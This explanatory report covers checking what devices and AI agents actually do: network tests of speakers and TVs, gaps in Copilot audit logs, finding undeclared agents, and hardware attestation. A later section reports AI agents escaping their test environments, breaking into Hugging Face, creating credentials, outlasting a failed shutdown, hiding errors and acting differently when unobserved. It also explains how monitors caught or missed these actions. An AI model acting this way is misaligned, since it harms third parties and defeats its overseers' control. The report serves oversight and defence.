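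The mute result covers two speakers from one product line and may not hold for other devices. The Northeastern lab says that mute buttons typically work through software, and TickTock's radio measurements suggested the same for four of eight devices. The lab was therefore experimenting with a mute outside the speaker, which would block the speaker's traffic until separate software hears the wake word. The owner would then have to trust that software and the router instead of the speaker.

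### What has changed in newer speakers

The 2019 and 2020 speaker studies tested assistants that predate those built on large language models. Amazon began releasing one of these newer assistants, Alexa+, in 2025. That March it also withdrew a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", saying that its new AI features relied on its servers. On a few Echo models, the setting had turned speech into text on the device and sent only the text. The change makes uploads easier to spot at the router.

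*Towards Energy-Efficient and Low-Latency Voice-Controlled Smart Homes* (2025) describes the Echo as relying entirely on Amazon's servers to recognise requests, so it can't recognise them when the internet is down. The basic pattern of a wake word, a burst of traffic and a reply should therefore still hold. The old thresholds may no longer apply, because a software update can change how much a speaker sends when idle or in use. An assistant that keeps listening for a follow-up question would also produce longer bursts for an innocent reason. Anyone testing a current speaker should therefore take new measurements of its traffic.

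### Televisions that report what is on screen

Many smart televisions identify what people watch through automatic content recognition (ACR). The set samples the picture or sound it is playing and reduces the samples to a fingerprint, a compact code that a server can match against a library of programmes. ACR does not need a microphone or record the room, but it is a form of recording that viewers may not know about. Researchers have used network traffic to test whether turning ACR off stops it.

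In *Watching TV with the Second-Party*, Anselmi, Callejo and colleagues (2024) tested Samsung and LG TVs in Britain and the United States. They ran hour-long sessions with broadcast channels, streaming apps, the home screen, and a laptop or games console connected by HDMI. They identified ACR traffic by looking for servers with "acr" in their names, then checked whether the traffic changed with the screen content and privacy settings.

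In Britain, the traffic was heaviest during broadcasts and when the television served only as a screen for another device. It was much lighter during Netflix and YouTube, which suggests that the sets were not sending fingerprints then. A device can also collect data more often than it sends them. LG's sets capture the picture every 10 milliseconds, according to the company's documentation, but the researchers saw traffic only every 15 seconds. Samsung's sets capture it every half second but sent data once a minute. Opting out stopped the ACR traffic on both brands.

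*Watching the Watchers*, a larger study from 2026, had less reassuring results. Researchers at Northeastern ran 5,943 automated experiments on 12 televisions, which together used the eight operating systems that run about 95% of American smart sets. They played the same content on every set, with ACR on and off, and picked out the servers whose traffic responded to what was on screen, so they didn't have to rely on companies putting "acr" in server names.

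Most of the sets stopped contacting the suspected ACR servers after the researchers opted out, but Samsung, Roku and Vizio sets did not, according to *Automatic content recognition on smart TVs and manufacturers' answers to 17 questions* (2026), which draws on The Verge's account of the study. Samsung's traffic fell, while Vizio's did not change. Because the traffic was encrypted, the researchers could not confirm that the remaining traffic was ACR data. Vizio said its traffic was routine operational data, such as diagnostics. Samsung said its sets stop collecting viewing data as soon as the user opts out. The 2024 result for Samsung may differ because the two teams tested different models at different times.

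RTINGS, a company that reviews televisions, ran its own test. *Why Smart TVs Track What You Watch* (Wood, 2026) reports that opting out worked in the cases where the testers could clearly identify the ACR traffic. Where they can't identify it, they can't tell whether it stopped.

A security flaw in Vidaa, an operating system used by Hisense, Toshiba and other brands, let the Northeastern team read the data in one case. In three hours they received ACR messages from more than a million televisions. Each message contained an audio fingerprint, the input in use and a permanent identifier for the television. Vidaa confirmed the flaw and added a login requirement.

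Traffic from a television that looks off is harder to interpret. Gamers Nexus showed in tests that a modified LG set could record in standby. It also examined an LG G5 with Wireshark, a free program that captures packets. *Your LG TV Could Be Listening To You* (Bradley, 2026) reports that the investigation found the set collecting data while off. LG rejects the investigation's broader claims. Packets leaving a set in standby prove that part of it is running, but not that it is recording, because software updates and diagnostics would also produce them.

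### Testing a speaker at home

A householder can do a simpler version of these experiments. The speaker needs to connect through a Wi-Fi access point that can save a copy of the speaker's traffic, such as a Raspberry Pi running the free program tcpdump, which Dubois's and Mitev's teams both used. The householder should start the capture before plugging in the speaker, because a device typically looks up most of its servers in the first few seconds.

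The next step is to capture a week of baseline traffic while nobody uses the speaker and the room is as quiet as possible. An hour is too short because if a device sends a large burst every ten hours, an hour-long baseline has a 90% chance of containing none, and a burst during the test would then look suspicious. A week would contain about 17 bursts.

The verifier prepares 20 one-minute periods, ten with sound and ten without, and puts them in random order. The sound should come from a player that is not connected to the speaker or the Wi-Fi, so that the player cannot cause the traffic. Leaving a few minutes between periods gives any delayed upload time to finish before the next period starts. The verifier then adds up the data the speaker sent during each period and the minute after it.

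If the speaker ignores the sound, the ten largest totals could fall in any of the 20 periods. The chance that they would all fall in the ten periods with sound is 1 in 184,756. This calculation assumes only that the order was random, so it doesn't depend on what normal traffic looks like. A misactivation would produce perhaps one or two large totals in the ten periods with sound, and the speaker's light and the app can help confirm it.

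The verifier runs the test with two kinds of sound: a wake word followed by a question, and ordinary speech without the wake word. The verifier then repeats both with the microphones muted, which gives four sets of results.

| Sound | Microphones on | Microphones muted |
|---|---|---|
| Wake word and question | Expect a burst nearly every time. If there is none, the setup cannot detect uploads. | Expect idle traffic. A burst means that the mute failed or something else caused the traffic. |
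| Ordinary speech | Expect idle traffic and perhaps a rare misactivation. Regular bursts suggest that the speaker is uploading conversation. | Expect idle traffic. |

If bursts follow ordinary speech and disappear when the speaker is muted, they probably depend on the microphones. If they continue, the verifier should look for another explanation, such as a motion sensor that detects the person starting the player, before accusing the maker. The same test works for a television if the verifier changes the picture instead of the sound and uses the ACR setting instead of the mute button.

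### Recordings that the router can miss

The test can fail if the device analyses sound itself and sends only the results. *From Sound to Occupancy* (2026) describes a room sensor that listens continuously to detect whether anyone is present. Every second, it turns the sound into a short list of numbers and sends the list to a server, without storing or transmitting the audio. If the list is always the same length, the sensor sends as much data from an empty room as during a conversation. This sensor is designed to protect privacy, but a device could hide a transcript in the same way by sending a fixed amount of text every second.

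A device that saves sound and uploads it at night would show no burst of traffic after a noise, and the LeakyPick tests excluded such devices. Amazon told Privacy International, in *The mystery of the Amazon Echo data*, that the Echo Dot stores little data locally, but that is the operator's own description. A verifier can look for delayed uploads by playing speech all day on a randomly chosen half of the test days and comparing daily traffic totals with the other half. This takes weeks, and an upload much smaller than the normal variation between days would still go unnoticed.

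A device with its own mobile connection can bypass the router. One check is to disconnect the router from the internet and ask the speaker a question that needs a server, such as tomorrow's weather. A correct answer suggests that the speaker has another connection, although it may have saved the forecast earlier. Failure to answer does not rule out a hidden modem used only for uploads. Capturing Wi-Fi packets from the air, which LeakyPick could also do, would reveal a device using a neighbour's Wi-Fi but not one using a mobile network.

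Traffic that looks suspicious may be innocent. Blocking a server shows whether the device needs it to work, but not what the device was sending there. The Northeastern lab could consistently block 8 of the 13 destinations that Echo devices contacted without affecting how they worked. To read what a device sends, someone has to get the data before it is encrypted or obtain the keys. *An Analysis of Amazon Echo's Network Behavior* (2021) describes how researchers modified a first-generation Echo and decrypted its communication with Amazon. Few people could do the same at home, and the results might not apply to a newer model.

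## Testing whether an audit log is complete

A router can show that a device sent data, but seldom what the device was doing. An organisation that lets an AI agent work on its files usually has a more detailed record, called an audit log, in which software records each action. If someone searches the log to find out whether the agent opened the payroll file last Tuesday and finds nothing, either the agent didn't open it or the log is missing an entry.

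### What an entry should contain

Each log entry should let an outsider work out who or what acted, when, on which data, with which tool and under whose authority. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) lists the fields that compliance guides specify, including the agent's identity, the person who authorised it, the data and their sensitivity, the operation, the result of any policy check, and a timestamp. The software should write each entry when the action happens, because if it reconstructs the entries at the end of a job, a crash halfway through may leave none.

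Microsoft's documentation describes a similar record for Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software. Each entry should identify the user, the time, the agent and its version, any plugins, and every file or email that Copilot accessed. The entry includes the prompt and response only as IDs. An investigator could therefore learn which file Copilot read for which employee, but not what the employee had asked.

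Authority is the hardest field to record well. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough when people and AI systems share high-risk work, because many failures come from unclear delegation or poor supervision. For example, an entry that reads "Approved by J. Smith" doesn't show whether Smith read the request before approving it.

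### Integrity and completeness

A log has integrity if nobody has altered or removed an entry since the software wrote it, but such a log can still omit half of what an agent did. A log is complete if every relevant event received an entry.

Most protections for logs address only integrity. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, lists completeness as a non-goal because the recorder can protect only the events that reach it.

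*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves that signatures and hashes on the operator's own entries cannot show that a log is complete. Suppose an operator submits a signed log in which an agent did only what it was allowed to do. The agent may have done nothing else, or it may also have emailed a customer list to a stranger without the software recording it. The log is identical in both cases, so every check on it gives the same result. A single authentic entry can prove that an agent exceeded its permissions, if the verifier has a full record of those permissions. To support the claim that the agent never exceeded them, the verifier needs independent records in which any violation would have appeared.

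The same work cites an experiment on an agent's harness, the software that runs the agent. The experimenters introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the harness's log of its own activity. A hash chain over that log, a common protection against tampering, detected none of them, while a log kept outside the harness revealed all 28. With only 28 cases, the outside log's true detection rate could still be about 90%, but the difference between the two results is too large to be due to chance.

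### How hash chains and Merkle trees expose changes

A hash chain ties each entry to the one before it. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls which tools an agent may use, every new row gets the next sequence number and a copy of the previous row's hash. The software then computes the new row's own hash from that previous hash, the sequence number and the row's contents. If H is the hash function and eₙ is the content of row n, then

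hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, n, eₙ).

Suppose each row of a five-row log stores its own hash and a copy of the previous row's hash, and somebody edits row 3. Row 3's contents no longer match its stored hash. If the editor recalculates that hash, the copy in row 4 is wrong, and correcting row 4 and its hash makes the copy in row 5 wrong. A verifier who recomputes the chain from the start will find the first break. Deleting a row from the middle also breaks the chain and leaves a gap in the numbering.

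However, an editor with full control of the log can recalculate every row from 3 to 5 to produce a consistent chain. An ordinary computer can do this quickly, even for a long log. Cutting off the last few rows is even easier, because the remaining rows still form a valid chain. Both changes are detectable only if somebody outside the operator's control has a copy of the latest hash from before the change. Neither a rewritten log nor a shortened one will contain that hash.

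The outside copy protects only the entries made before the outsider took it. If outsiders take a new copy every hour, the operator has up to an hour to rewrite recent entries unnoticed. Outsiders should also compare their copies with each other, since an operator could keep two logs and show a different one to each auditor. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders still have to trust an operator that runs its own log, even if the log is append-only, meaning that it accepts new entries but no changes.

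Checking a single entry against the latest hash is slow with a chain, because the verifier has to recompute every later row. A Merkle tree makes this much faster. The software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains, which is called the root. In a log of eight entries, proving that entry 3 belongs takes three other hashes:

1. The verifier hashes entry 3 and combines it with the hash of entry 4.
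2. The verifier combines the result with the joint hash of entries 1 and 2.
3. The verifier combines that result with the joint hash of entries 5 to 8, and compares the outcome with the root.

Each additional hash doubles the size of log that the proof can cover, so 20 hashes are enough for about a million entries (2²⁰). With 32-byte hashes, that proof takes 640 bytes. The operator can also prove that one entry is genuine without revealing the others. Certificate Transparency, a public system for logging the certificates that identify websites, uses Merkle trees so that anyone can audit it.

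A hash chain or hash tree does not reveal that an event was never logged. Attestation can provide evidence of which logging software a machine loaded, but software that loaded correctly may still fail to record events.

### Files missing from Microsoft 365 Copilot's log

On July 4, 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without its audit log recording that it had accessed the file. Korman had been trying to generate log entries to test a new product. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that a user could cause this on purpose simply by telling Copilot how to present its answer. It could also happen by accident, so an organisation's log might have gaps even if no employee had tried to hide anything.

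Accounts differ slightly on what was missing. Korman described the log as empty, but according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records*, it recorded the interaction but not the name of the file. If so, a verifier who only counted entries would have found the right number and not noticed that the file name was missing.

Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft the same day. By July 10 Copilot's behaviour had changed, although Microsoft's case tracker still listed its staff as trying to reproduce the problem. Microsoft later told Korman that it would complete the fix on August 17. In an independent check of one form of request, Office 365 for IT Pros then asked Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it, and found the file details in the audit record.

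heise online's *AI assistant* reports that Michael Bargury, a co-founder of an AI security company, described the gap at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, before Korman's report. Customers could have had incomplete logs for at least a year. Nobody has published an estimate of how many file accesses went unrecorded.

Microsoft rated the flaw "important", one level below "critical", and told Korman on August 14 that it did not plan to notify customers. It also declined to issue a CVE, a public identifier for a security flaw. It first said that it issues CVEs when customers have to act to protect themselves, whereas this fix would reach them automatically. When Korman objected that this did not match its published policy, Microsoft replied that the flaw fell below the severity threshold. Korman accepts that the second explanation fits the policy but disagrees with the policy.

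Some customers may have needed to act even though the fix was automatic and they had nothing to install. A company that had relied on the log to clear an employee, or to show a regulator who had seen medical records, would want to reopen the question, but it could do so only if it knew about the gap.

### Unlogged changes in Copilot Studio

Microsoft also sells Copilot Studio, with which organisations build their own agents. In August 2025 researchers at the monitoring company Datadog found that its log was missing several kinds of administrative action, as Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, explains. They created an agent, changed its settings, shared it and published it, then compared the log with Microsoft's list of the events it should contain. After 30 minutes they found entries for the agent's creation and for a general system call. They waited 24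 hours in case the others were late, but four kinds never appeared:

- changing how users of the agent must sign in
- changing the settings of a separate log that can record the agent's conversations
- sharing the agent with other people
- publishing a new version of it.

These gaps are worse in combination than any one of them alone. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have opened it to anonymous users, turned off the record of its conversations and published the changed agent without creating a log entry for any of these steps. The anonymous conversations would also have been missing from the main audit log, because it records only signed-in users.

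Datadog reported the problem on September 2, and Microsoft fixed it by October 5. Datadog's retest that month found all four events in the log. By November 13, the events for changes to sign-in settings and conversation logging had become unreliable again. Microsoft worked on another fix, and in January 2026 one of the two events appeared some of the time. On March 2, Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the fault. In an article dated March 10, Knowles describes both events as still inconsistent and reports no later repair.

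In a February post on Microsoft's support forum, a user reported a related fault. After changing an agent's sign-in settings, the user found an entry labelled as a change to the agent's icon (sachinajjaplar, 2026, *Copilot Studio Auditing*). This is one person's test, but it suggests that events can also be lost through mislabelling. An investigator searching for changes to sign-in settings would miss this one, even though the log contains an entry from the right time.

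### Seeding a log with known actions

Datadog's method applies a positive control to a log. Repeating the known actions many times makes it possible to estimate how often the log misses them. A careful version has five steps.

1. **List the kinds of action to test.** The software maker's list of logged events is a good start, but it may omit actions that nobody thought to log.
2. **Keep a separate record.** For each action, the verifier writes down the time, the account, the file and the entry that should result. The operator should not see this record before handing over the log.
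3. **Act at random times through ordinary accounts.** An operator who recognises the test could log it with unusual care. Some of the actions should fall in the busiest hours, because a log that works in a quiet system may drop entries under load.
4. **Wait for late entries.** The waiting time should be fixed beforehand.
5. **Match the entries one by one.** Totals can mislead, since Microsoft notes that a single action in Copilot Studio can trigger several entries. The verifier should also check the fields, because an entry without the file's name counts as a failure.

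Suppose the verifier reads 300 files through an agent and all 300 reads appear in the log. If the log missed each read independently with probability m, the chance that all 300 would appear is (1 − m)³⁰⁰, which is 4.9% for m = 1%. The verifier can therefore say with 95% confidence that the log misses less than about 1% of actions of this kind. As a rule of thumb, if all n test actions are logged, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 actions.

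One missing entry proves that the log is incomplete, but the verifier can still estimate how much is missing. If the verifier checks for 300 entries and finds 299, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of entries missing from the log is about 1.6%.

Even a low missing rate can leave many actions unrecorded. If a test finds all 300 of its reads in the log, an agent that reads 10,000 files a day could still be making nearly 100 unlogged reads a day. If the missing reads cluster, for example because the log fails for ten minutes each night, a test run outside those ten minutes will find none of them.

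Most importantly, the result applies only to the kind of action tested. Before August 2025, 300 ordinary requests to Copilot might all have produced correct log entries, while a slightly different request for the same files did not. In Copilot Studio, the log recorded when someone created an agent but not when someone shared it. The calculation treats the 300 actions as a random sample of everything of interest, so a test made up only of file reads can't show whether the log records changes to sign-in settings.

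Spreading 300 actions over 20 kinds gives 15 of each. That would expose any kind the log always misses, but a kind it misses one time in ten would have a 21% chance of going undetected. Testing every kind 300 times takes 6,000 actions, which a script can perform. The script also has to run again after software updates. Datadog's October retest, for example, was correct but out of date by mid-November.

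### Comparing the log with independent records

Seeded actions test whether the log records what the verifier does, but they are weak evidence of whether it records an agent or employee who avoids it on purpose. To check for deliberate avoidance, the verifier needs traces of the same activity in someone else's records.

| Independent record | What to compare with the log | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
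| Storage system's record of file access | Each file that the agent's account opened | Files that the agent copied earlier |
| Bill from the company that supplies the model | The number of requests, or the amount of text processed | Models that run on the organisation's own computers |
| Network records | Each connection from the agent's machine to another service | Actions within the machine, and the contents of encrypted traffic |

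The verifier should compare the log and the storage record in both directions. A file access in the storage record with no matching log entry suggests an omission, while a log entry with no matching file access may be fabricated or may reflect a fault in the storage record. Charges that match no entry in any log may come from an undeclared agent. Before drawing such conclusions, the verifier should use a few seeded actions to measure the difference between the two systems' clocks, because a difference of two minutes could make genuine entries look unmatched.

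Comparing two records can also give an estimate of how many events are missing from both. Suppose the audit log lists 9,600 file reads, the storage record lists 9,000, and 8,640 appear in both. The audit log lists 96% of the reads in the storage record. If it lists the same share of all reads, the true total is 9,600 / 0.96, or 10,000. The two records together contain 9,960 different reads, so about 40 are missing from both.

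This estimate assumes that the two records fail independently. If one fault removes the same reads from both, the true number of missing reads is higher than the estimate, and comparing the records won't reveal the problem. For example, Korman explains that when Copilot reads a file for a user, Microsoft's log is designed to record a Copilot interaction but no ordinary file access. A customer who searched the ordinary file-access entries for a second trace of the read would have found none, whether or not the Copilot entry was correct.

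Independence also depends on who controls the records. The storage and network records may belong to the same operator as the audit log, and an administrator with access to all three can make them agree. A bill from another company is harder to alter, though it is much less detailed. It can show that an agent processed ten times as much text as the log accounts for, but not which files the text came from.

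### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs will have to cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and monitor its operation.

The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Their logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

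Providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Other laws can change the period. Microsoft keeps its audit records of other companies' AI applications for 180 days, slightly less than six months, so a deployer that relied on them for a high-risk system would need to export them before they expire.

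None of these duties applies yet. They were originally due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them.

| High-risk system | When the logging duties apply |
|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment or remote biometric identification | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
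| Systems already on the market before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly after that date |
| Systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

An assistant that summarises office documents is not high-risk for that reason alone, so these rules would not have covered most uses of Copilot. Article 12 also does not prescribe a test for missing entries or protection against tampering. Technical standards are supposed to supply these details. A draft standard on AI system logging from the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) describes validation as ensuring that log data are accurate, complete and free of tampering. It also requires providers to document how the system handles failures, such as running out of memory for the log.

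Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that neither this standard nor its European counterpart was final. The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), includes a requirement to keep reassessing which events to log. The ISO/IEC draft lets organisations select events according to risk, so a log could contain everything on the provider's list and still omit the action under investigation. An auditor therefore needs the list and the reasons for it, as well as the log.

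## Finding AI agents that run without being declared

An audit log covers only the agents that somebody has connected to it. If an employee, without telling anyone, writes a script that sends customer emails to a model every night, the organisation has no log of it to test and must first find out that the agent exists.

Undeclared agents often have a harmless origin, such as a pilot project that nobody switched off, but a search may also find one that an intruder installed.

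### Five records to compare with the inventory

The search starts with an inventory of every approved agent. Each entry should list the person responsible, the agent's purpose, the machine it runs on, the accounts and keys it uses, and the date its approval expires. A key is a secret string that a program sends with each request to a model provider to identify the account to charge. The organisation then compares the inventory with records that agents leave simply by running.

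| Record | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and keys in use | Agents that use the organisation's own accounts | Agents that share an approved agent's key or use an employee's personal account |
| Spending on model services | Agents that a team pays for itself, including through expense claims | Free services, and AI features that come with other software |
| Outbound connections to model providers | Agents on the office network, whoever pays for them | Machines on other networks, and agents that reach a model through another company's service |
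| Scheduled jobs | Agents that run briefly at set times and are idle during an inspection | Agents that start when something happens, such as the arrival of an email |
| Processes on machines | Programs running at the time, including models stored on the machine | Machines that nobody inspects, and programs that run only between inspections |

A model that runs locally is the hardest to find because it makes no calls to a provider, uses no key and adds nothing to the bill, so three of the five records may show nothing. It still appears in the list of processes, often as a program using several gigabytes of memory. It also needs an account to open the organisation's files, but if it runs under the login of the employee who installed it, its activity may look like that person's ordinary work.

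Connections to an AI provider are easy to spot because encryption doesn't hide their destination. However, an employee typing questions into a chatbot may contact the same servers as an agent. Timing can help tell the two apart, since few employees send a request every ten minutes all night, but it won't expose an agent that runs only while its owner is working.

A process list shows only what is running when it is taken. If an agent runs for four minutes in every hour, a check at a random moment has a 6.7% chance of catching it, and 30 such checks have an 87% chance of catching it at least once. Checks at noon will never catch an agent that runs only at two in the morning, which is why the list of scheduled jobs matters.

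As a positive control, someone outside the search team starts two harmless unregistered agents, one using a model hosted by a provider and one using a local model, and checks whether the team finds them.

### Reconciling 40 approved agents with 52 active keys

Suppose a company has 40 approved agents, each with one registered key, and its model provider lists 52 keys used in the past 30 days. All 40 registered keys are on the list, so the company has 12 others to explain. If five approved agents had not run during that period, only 35 of the listed keys would match and 17 would need an explanation. As with log entries, the company therefore has to match the keys one by one rather than just comparing totals.

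For each unexplained key, the investigator looks up who created it, which machine sends the requests and when, then asks the likely owner.

| Key | What the records show | Explanation | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41, 42, 43 | Requests from the same machines as three approved agents | The agents received new keys, but part of their software still uses the old ones | Updates the software and cancels the old keys |
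| 44, 45 | Requests from a test server during office hours | Test copies of two approved agents | Adds the copies to the inventory, because they can open real files |
| 46, 47, 48 | Irregular requests from three laptops, with none while their owners are on leave | Employees typing questions into a chat program | Records the keys as personal use |
| 49 | A job at 2:00 every night, set up by someone who left in March | An undeclared agent that summarises complaints | Stops it until somebody takes responsibility for it |
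| 50 | A request within seconds of each email to the sales team | An undeclared agent that drafts replies | Suspends it for review |
| 51 | A request from a finance computer every ten minutes, day and night | An undeclared agent that copies figures from invoices | Limits it to one folder, then registers it |
| 52 | Requests from an unfamiliar address outside the company, and no known owner | Possibly a stolen key | Cancels the key at once, keeps the records and investigates |

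Three of the keys belong to undeclared agents and two to unregistered test copies. The holder of key 52 is still unknown, since cancelling the key stops its use without revealing who had it.

If nobody claims a key and nothing suggests theft, the company can suspend it during working hours and see whether anything breaks. Suspending is safer than deleting because the company can quickly restore the key. Someone may still need the key even if nothing breaks at first, because an agent that prepares quarterly accounts might not fail for three months.

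The company then checks the other records. An expense claim for $40 a month leads to an agent that a marketing employee runs through a personal account. A process list shows a local model sorting job applications on an engineer's computer. Neither uses a company key, so a search of the keys alone would have found only three of these five undeclared agents.

### OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in

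An agent on the approved list can still do things that nobody approved. In 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, disclosed that their agents had acted outside their test environments. The companies or their testing partners had started these runs on purpose, so a complete inventory would have included the runs, but not the undeclared actions that followed.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign to May 12, when an agent in a training run left a message for other agents in an internal service. On May 26 an agent reached the internet. OpenAI had not enabled internet access or communication between agents in many of these training environments. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May, but its significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled an outage the agents caused in early July. Later that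 month, agents in cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face's systems.

An alert about unusual use of credentials exposed the agents on July 19. That was 68 days after the first message and eight days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face had already noticed the intrusion and publicly disclosed it on July 16, before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an agent in a separate test created a new administrator credential. A company that checks only the credentials it has issued could miss one created by an agent, so the reconciliation has to start from the credentials in use.

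OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a task. They covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI found afterwards that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had used the incident to make its monitors better at detecting this behaviour.

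OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning (training through rewards). According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the new system also examines the model's internal activity at every token (fragment of text) and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated reviewers. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power a model needs (CNN, 2026). For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

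### The shutdown that failed on September 20

Less than a month after OpenAI described these changes, another agent got onto the public internet. It was supposed to search a stored copy of the web during training but reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). This time monitoring flagged the activity in 15 minutes. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model kept running for about two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). If the alert counted as one of the most severe, that was five times as long as OpenAI's rule allowed.

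OpenAI stopped the run and later paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had verified that the security gap was closed and tested the system further. On October 23, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI's frontier models would no longer have internet access during training.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the newer controls. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and a model's output stops within 35 seconds of an order. The 35 seconds are counted from the order, not from the agent's first forbidden action, so if detection still took 15 minutes, that delay would make up nearly all of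 the time the agent had to act. A shutdown system also needs a positive control, such as a harmless run that staff order to stop.

### Anthropic's search through old test runs

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the review, which began on July 23 and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. The earliest activity dated from April, about three months before the review. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the activity either.

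The review missed a fourth incident, from January, because it overlooked a set of transcripts. Anthropic found it in August, about seven months later, while gathering material for METR. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Finding the four known incidents again is evidence that the search can detect incidents that leave similar traces, but not ones that leave different traces.

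Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that before July, the company monitored some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find events this rare. The four incidents involved seven runs, so a random 1% sample would have had only about a 7% chance of including any of them.

Anthropic now runs a classifier during its tests. If a model aggressively probes its environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Each of the seven runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so even an alert after an hour would have left time to intervene.

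Anthropic had also reduced the number of accounts with standing access to sensitive systems, blocked outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default and expanded its monitoring of individual machines. Most of this work came before the July disclosures. These measures make accounts, connections and processes easier to check, but they did not help with these incidents because they happened in a testing partner's environment. An organisation's inventory therefore has to include agents that contractors run for it. Anthropic now asks partners that test unreleased models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards to verify that the test environment is isolated before each test and to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout.

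When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the three incidents from its first review, the live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. Another monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the case that worried Anthropic most. In that run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library while repeatedly stating that its environment was simulated, and the monitor treated that claim as true. A monitor that relies on a model's reasoning can be wrong because the model's own account is wrong, as can a person who asks the model what it is doing.

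OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found two unsanctioned actions by GPT-5.6 Sol during its tests. The institute also reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5, which had deliberately been given internet access in that case.

### Whether the agents were hiding

Most of the evidence is of agents that nobody noticed, not agents that tried to hide. Anthropic found that Claude did not try to hide evidence of its actions in any of the four incidents. OpenAI's agents communicated through channels that it had not approved, but they wrote openly about their plans in their reasoning and used the internal service so heavily that it went down. Records of their activity existed, but nobody understood them for weeks.

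Some incidents hint at concealment. OpenAI made further cases public on September 16 (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*), and these included models hiding errors, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*. Hiding an error is different from hiding that an agent is running, but it can also mislead an investigator. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about its incident, the model more readily admitted possible harm if told that no outside observer would see the answer.

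The known cases are also a biased sample, because an agent that hid successfully would not be among them. Anthropic searched transcripts, so it could not have found activity that left no trace in them. The lack of concealment in these incidents is therefore better evidence about the agents involved than about agents in general.

You can find an agent that isn't hiding in almost any record, if someone reads the record and knows whom to tell. To find one that is hiding, you need records it can't change, such as a model provider's bill. By July 19, for example, OpenAI's agents had administrator access to one of the company's computing clusters, which could have let them alter its list of processes or scheduled jobs.

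## What hardware attestation can and cannot prove

Hardware attestation is a chip's signed statement about the software loaded on it. A verifier can ask for it when they can't rely on a server's own list of running programs. Cloud companies already use attestation to reassure customers whose data they process, and some researchers hope to use it to check what AI companies run.

### From a key in the chip to a signed report

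According to *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the industry standards body Trusted Computing Group, each device leaves the factory with a unique pair of keys and a certificate from its manufacturer. The device signs with its secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Attestation then takes five steps.

1. When the server starts, each piece of software hashes the next piece before running it.
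2. The chip adds each hash to a register, a small protected store that software can add to but not overwrite.
3. The verifier sends the server a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before.
4. The chip signs a report that contains the register's value, the nonce and the versions of its own built-in software.
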